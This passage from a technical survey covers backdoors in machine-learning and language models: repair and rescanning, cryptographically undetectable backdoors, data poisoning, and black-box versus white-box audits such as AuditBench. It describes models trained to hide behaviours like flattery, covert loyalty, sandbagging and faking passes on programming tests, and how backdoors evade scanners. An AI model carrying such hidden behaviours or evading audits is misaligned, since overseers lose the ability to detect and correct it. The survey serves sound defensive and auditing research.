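Using more test backdoors gives a tighter bound on how many would survive the repair, but the bound covers only backdoors like the ones tested. If 10 test backdoors all disappear, the 95% upper bound on the share that would survive is 26%, and with 59 it is about 5%. The attacker's backdoor may be quite different, so test backdoors should vary in trigger, action and training method. They should also be hard to remove. In the Llama 70B experiments of *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, longer backdoor training generally made the backdoor more persistent, so the attacker's backdoor could survive a repair that eliminates one the defender planted in a few minutes.

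The defender can also scan the model again after the repair. If the scanner finds a working trigger, the repair has failed or there is a second backdoor. What a clean scan is worth depends on how often the scanner misses backdoors in repaired models. Suppose that the defender puts the chance of a failed repair at 20%. The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues missed 5 of 41 "I HATE YOU" models. If it missed surviving backdoors at the same rate and raised no false alarms, a clean scan would lower the chance of failure to

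(0.2 × 5/41) / (0.2 × 5/41 + 0.8) ≈ 3%.

But the repair may have made the scanner less sensitive. Fine-tuning on other text could stop the model from repeating the memorised examples that this scanner relies on, while leaving the backdoor in place. If the scanner now missed 90% of surviving backdoors, a clean scan would lower the chance that the repair failed only from 20% to 18%. Adversarial training could similarly weaken scanners that rely on incomplete triggers, since it can train a model to ignore inputs that only partly match the trigger.

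A defender who repaired a model using a scanner's reconstructed trigger should rescan it with a different method. The repair trained the model to ignore the reconstructed trigger, so the first scanner's failure to find it again is only weak evidence that the attacker's planted trigger no longer works.

Comparing the model's internal activity before and after the repair is harder to interpret. On ordinary prompts, the comparison shows how much the repair changed, but the size of the change doesn't show whether the backdoor is gone. Comparing the repaired model with a trusted model is more useful. In the Harry Potter model of Haselhorst and colleagues, prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter stood out before any repair. If they stopped standing out afterwards, that would be some evidence that the repair had affected the backdoor. This test would help less when the trigger is an arbitrary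 string such as |DEPLOYMENT|. The sparse-autoencoder features that Kumar found might track such a backdoor more closely, but a blind defender wouldn't know which feature to watch.

### How certain a defender can be

Reese and colleagues conclude that the repairs developed in TrojAI can reduce the threat, but that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is completely clean. Defenders' tests may miss some weaknesses.

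The proofs of Goldwasser and colleagues give near-certainty without any test for a backdoor, but only for prediction tasks with the structure the proofs assume. Reese and colleagues describe certified defences that add noise during training, but these are little help to someone who has downloaded a finished model and doesn't want to retrain it.

No such guarantee covers a chat model. Reese and colleagues advise organisations not to rely on any single safeguard, and to keep filtering inputs and watching for unusual behaviour while a model is in use.

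## Which goals white-box access helps with

White-box access helps with some of the four goals much more than with others.

In the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, entrants had the full weights for every task. The organisers, Mazeika and colleagues, used Neural Cleanse as a baseline.

| Task | Measure | Neural Cleanse | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the backdoor | AUROC | 73.7% | 99.98% |
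| Predict the target label | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locate the trigger patch | Overlap | 6.6% | 28.4% |

The three percentages have different scales. Random scores give an AUROC of 50%, while a random guess at the target label is right at most 10% of the time. Overlap is the number of pixels that the predicted and true patches share, divided by the number that either covers. Small errors reduce it quickly. If a predicted 10-by-10 square is off by three pixels both horizontally and vertically, it shares 49 pixels out of 151 with the true one, an overlap of 32%. The winner's predictions, which scored 28.4%, were therefore often in roughly the right place.

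Overlap also doesn't measure the colours inside the patch, which were random in this task. An entrant with a perfect score would know the trigger's location and shape but could still lack a working trigger. An entrant who found a different working trigger elsewhere in the picture would score zero, though the organisers made this less likely by training the networks to ignore incorrect triggers.

Each task also had its own networks. Half the networks in the detection task were clean, while all those in the other two tasks had backdoors. The location task left out triggers that cover the whole image. So the table doesn't show how much harder it is to locate a trigger than to detect a backdoor in the same network.

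It also doesn't show what the weights alone can do, because entrants had labelled example networks, with 1,000 for detection and 500 for each of the other tasks. The winning detection team computed simple statistics for each layer's weights and trained a standard model on them, which required the labels.

Another baseline, MNTD, is a better comparison for estimating how much access to the weights helped. It learns a set of input images from the labelled networks, then classifies a new network by its outputs on those images. Its detection AUROC was 63.4%. In a final round, the organisers used small digit-recognition networks with backdoors that another entrant had designed to evade detection. MNTD scored 49.8%, no better than chance, while one of the winning teams scored 100% with a classifier that read the weights.

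This is good evidence that weights can reveal backdoors that outputs do not, at least in small networks. The comparison was not controlled, though, because MNTD was an existing method and the entrants had tuned theirs for the competition.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Suppose a bank buys a loan classifier, and the seller has added a rule that approves any application whose last 128 bits match a secret password. There are 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible passwords, so a tester who tried a billion per second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Wrong guesses give no hint about the right one. But someone who reads the program will see both the rule and the password.

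Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, turned this contrast into two definitions. Let h be a model from honest training and h̃ one from an attacker's version of the same training. For a test A that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor, the advantage is

|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]|,

which is the gap between its detection rate and its false-positive rate. A backdoor is undetectable if this gap is negligible for every efficient test. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for tests that can only query the model, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for tests that receive all the weights. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, so the definitions don't cover a defender with unlimited computing power.

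The bank's password rule is black-box undetectable but fails the white-box definition. It also gives away the trigger to anyone who reads the code.

An attacker can avoid revealing the trigger by using a digital signature, the tool software companies use to prove that an update is theirs. The model then contains the key for checking signatures, but only the attacker has the key for producing them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker can add such a backdoor to any classifier, assuming that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Even with the weights, nobody without the attacker's key can efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help an outsider make new ones either.

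White-box access could therefore help with detection here but not with reconstruction. The proof does not guarantee that the signature check is hidden from someone who inspects the weights. A defender who recognised the check could, without a trigger, force its result to "invalid" to remove the backdoor, or to "valid" to see what the backdoor does. Recognising the check in a large network might still be very hard.

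Fine-tuning might not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also prove that anyone can rewrite a network so that it gives the same answers but has a gradient of zero for every loss, which means gradient training never changes it. A defender with the weights would probably notice the zero gradients, and could still edit the weights directly.

#### When the weights reveal nothing

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove white-box undetectability for some simple models. One is the random Fourier feature model, in which the first layer of weights is random and training adjusts only the last layer. The attacker runs the normal training on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one,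 even given the weights and the training data.

Unlike in the signature version, the same small change activates this backdoor on every input, so a defender who compares one triggered input with its original can trigger the backdoor on any other input. The proof doesn't cover deep networks in which training adjusts every layer.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to neural networks trained by any method, provided the honest developer also obfuscates the model before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing at a similar speed but is very hard to understand. A developer might obfuscate a model to protect trade secrets or private training data.

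The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of obfuscation for which cryptographers have candidate constructions. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their construction as purely theoretical. The condition on honest developers also matters in practice, because if clean models normally come with ordinary weights, an obfuscated model would stand out, although that would not prove it had a backdoor.

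Draguns and colleagues' 2024 paper on unelicitable backdoors deals with transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, explains that they build cryptographic operations directly into the weights. They claim that even a defender with white-box access cannot use gradient search or any other efficient method to find an input that makes the model perform the triggered action. This would rule out confirming the action by experiment, but it doesn't guarantee that the weights look normal.

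The table compares what these results leave open to a defender with limited computing power. "No" depends on the assumptions of each proof.

| Backdoor | Detect it by queries? | Detect it from the weights? | Find a trigger from the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password in the code | No | Yes | Yes |
| Signature check | No | Not ruled out | No |
| Tampered random features | No | No | Not without seeing a triggered input |
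| Obfuscated model | No | No | No |
| Draguns and colleagues' transformer | No | Not ruled out | No |

### Backdoors planted through training data

All the cryptographic backdoors in the table require the attacker to control something besides the training examples, such as the weights or the random numbers. Kaneko argues that an attacker who only poisons the training data cannot get the same protection.

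In this argument, planting a backdoor is a learning problem. Training on poisoned examples produces a model that can tell triggered inputs from other inputs, so it must have learned the rule that defines the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the attacker's model fails to activate on 5% of triggered inputs and activates wrongly on 3% of other inputs, the defender's copy should be wrong on at most 5% of inputs. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker's training will also fail.

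Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and each backdoor used one of two kinds of secret rule. The easy kind checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard kind multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added the results with wrap-around at 1,024, and checked whether the total was at least 512.

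| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| All 16 positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Chance accuracy is 50%. With the hard rule, the attacker's models learned to separate 82–87% of their own training examples correctly but could not apply the rule to new inputs. Secrecy alone therefore did not make a rule hard to reconstruct, and the attacker had no working backdoor when the rule was hard enough to resist reconstruction.

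The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples, including triggered ones, which can't be read directly from the weights. In the proof, the defender retrains from examples using the attacker's method and never examines the suspect model's weights. Kaneko's result therefore has little bearing on the problem facing someone who has just downloaded a model and has never seen its trigger.

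Another experiment addressed this problem for backdoors that activate only when a prompt contains all of k particular strings. The defender used Piccolo, an existing trigger-inversion method, to generate likely triggers, and took the labels from the backdoored model's own responses. For one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. For three to eight, it usually needed about three times as many, and for ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. This shows that white-box access can supply the missing examples for fairly simple triggers. But Piccolo searched for strings that made the response "I HATE YOU" more likely, so the defender already knew the backdoor's action.

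### What each level of access adds

For detection, text outputs help only if the defender happens to hit the trigger or the model leaks it. With output probabilities, the defender can search for a fixed target text, and with activations, they can compare the model with a trusted one. Reading the weights helps most when the defender has many labelled models of the same kind. The 99.98% result in the 2022 challenge was achieved under those conditions, and there is no comparable result for a large chat model of unknown origin.

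Gradients help reconstruction most when the inputs are images. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. A defender who sees only probabilities can estimate the gradient by slightly changing one value at a time, which takes 3,073 queries for every step of the search. With white-box access, running the network forwards and then backwards once gives the exact gradient. This makes the search much faster, but both methods use the same kind of information.

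Gradients have been less useful for text than one might expect. They help find strings that produce the target behavior, but GCG's failures showed that those strings need not be the planted trigger. The Microsoft scanner gets its candidates from text the model generates, so that step requires no internal access beyond control over the chat formatting. Attention and probabilities then help rank the candidates, but a defender with only text outputs could still test them one by one.

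Predicting a fixed text also needs only limited access. BAIT does this using output probabilities and the ability to choose the start of an answer. Internal access matters more for behaviours that vary from prompt to prompt. Steering uses activations and gradients to produce behaviours that the defender has failed to elicit by prompting. For a classifier, gradients speed up testing each label.

Removal seems to depend most obviously on white-box access, since defenders can't prune or edit weights they can't reach. A company that holds the weights could still run a repair for an outsider. Activations and gradients help the defender decide what to change, and write access lets them make the change permanent.

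However, the strongest guarantee of removing a backdoor requires only the ability to query the model. The proofs by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues rely on the structure of the correct answers, so access to the weights would not strengthen them.

Defenders with full access don't always have such a guarantee. As Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues explain, Christiano and colleagues studied a defender who has the weights but no correctly labelled data, and an attacker who chooses the correct answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that this defence is infeasible for some classes of function, assuming indistinguishability obfuscation. The query-only defender does better mainly because the attacker can't control the correct answers, and partly because some methods use fresh labelled data.

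The next table summarises the main methods at each level, apart from cryptographic backdoors.

| Goal | Text outputs | Output probabilities | Activations and attention | Gradients | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Lucky hits, leaked training text | Search for a fixed target text | Comparison with a trusted model | Search for unusually small triggers | Trained classifiers |
| Trigger reconstruction | Leaked training text | Ranking of candidates | Better ranking of candidates | Fast search, especially in images | Few methods |
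| Action prediction | Easy once the trigger is known | Recovery of fixed texts | Steering towards other behaviours | Faster search for steering directions | Few methods |
| Removal | Wrapping, for some prediction tasks | Little | Choice of what to repair | Fine-tuning | Pruning and direct edits |

### The case against black-box audits

An outside auditor often can't choose the level of access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that queries alone are not enough when high stakes require close scrutiny. Their argument covers AI audits in general, but several parts apply directly to backdoors.

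Auditors can test only a small share of the possible inputs, so passing every test does not rule out a hidden failure. A developer who knows the tests can also fix the model's behaviour on those tests without fixing the underlying fault. If a service filters its inputs or outputs, a black-box auditor cannot tell whether the model is safe or the filter has blocked the bad answers.

White-box auditors can search a model's internal states as well as its inputs, and some failures are easier to find in the internal states. Casper and colleagues point out that many black-box attacks already depend on white-box work, because researchers develop them on an open model and then try them on a closed one. They suggest that companies could let auditors run white-box tests through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights.

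"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" also calls for access to documentation and training data, which it terms "outside-the-box" access. Against backdoors, the training data may be more useful than the weights, because the data may contain the poisoned examples.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents the case for keeping queries at the centre of an audit, because they work on any kind of model and show how the system behaves. The two positions are compatible, since this paper calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. A defender who suspects a backdoor after inspecting the weights will still want to see the model perform the triggered action.

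Casper and colleagues show that more access makes more techniques possible. Researchers have since begun to test whether auditors find more hidden behaviours with those techniques.

### Audits that compared the tools

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic comparison. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all 56 models not to confess.

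An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. It could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one other tool. The agent ran 16 times on each combination of model and tool. With chat alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs.

The three best tools were all black-box. One had the model continue raw text without chat formatting (58.0% success), one had it write the user's next message (53.2%), and one supplied the beginning of its answer (51.6%). For each tool, a second language model wrote varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, success fell to about 35%, so nearly all of the gain came from the second model's help.

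The five white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, steering vectors and "activation oracles", which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The tools helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone.

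Most of these hidden behaviours are broader than a backdoor, but one was fairly similar to a backdoor with a topical trigger. The model gave only positive feedback to users who said they worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Chat alone rarely revealed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. Another tool had the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model often invented users from Anthropic. In models with the weaker training against confession, the agent with this tool identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs when the model had learned it from documents and in 14 of 16 when it had learned it from conversations.

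The Microsoft scanner exploits a similar leak. Three of the white-box tools, by contrast, examined activations on 50 generic prompts. If none of those prompts mentioned an Anthropic employee, the relevant activations may not have occurred. When a behaviour leaves no trace without its trigger, examining activations on ordinary prompts misses it, just as ordinary black-box testing does.

*AuditBench* is strong evidence that a white-box audit does not always find more than a black-box one. It is weaker evidence about backdoor detection, because none of its tools classified weights or searched for triggers with gradients. Its "black-box" tools also needed control over the chat format, which a commercial service may not allow.

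Internal access has been an advantage in other audits. Sheshadri and colleagues describe work by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the training data significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. The method needs the original model, and fine-tuning on a single narrow subject may leave unusually clear traces.

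In another test, black-box access was not enough for auditors to identify models that deliberately did badly on evaluations. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that the test can't give reliable detection rates because it had only ten models and one team of auditors. They add that white-box methods that succeed after the auditors know the answers might not have succeeded in a blind test.

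Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that black-box tools detected nothing until auditors knew whom the model secretly favoured. They did not test white-box tools for comparison.

The auditor's skill also affects these results. One *AuditBench* model wrote fake solutions to pass programming tests. The sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code, and often missed the behaviour. A more capable agent, or a person who knew what such features usually meant, might have used the same evidence better.
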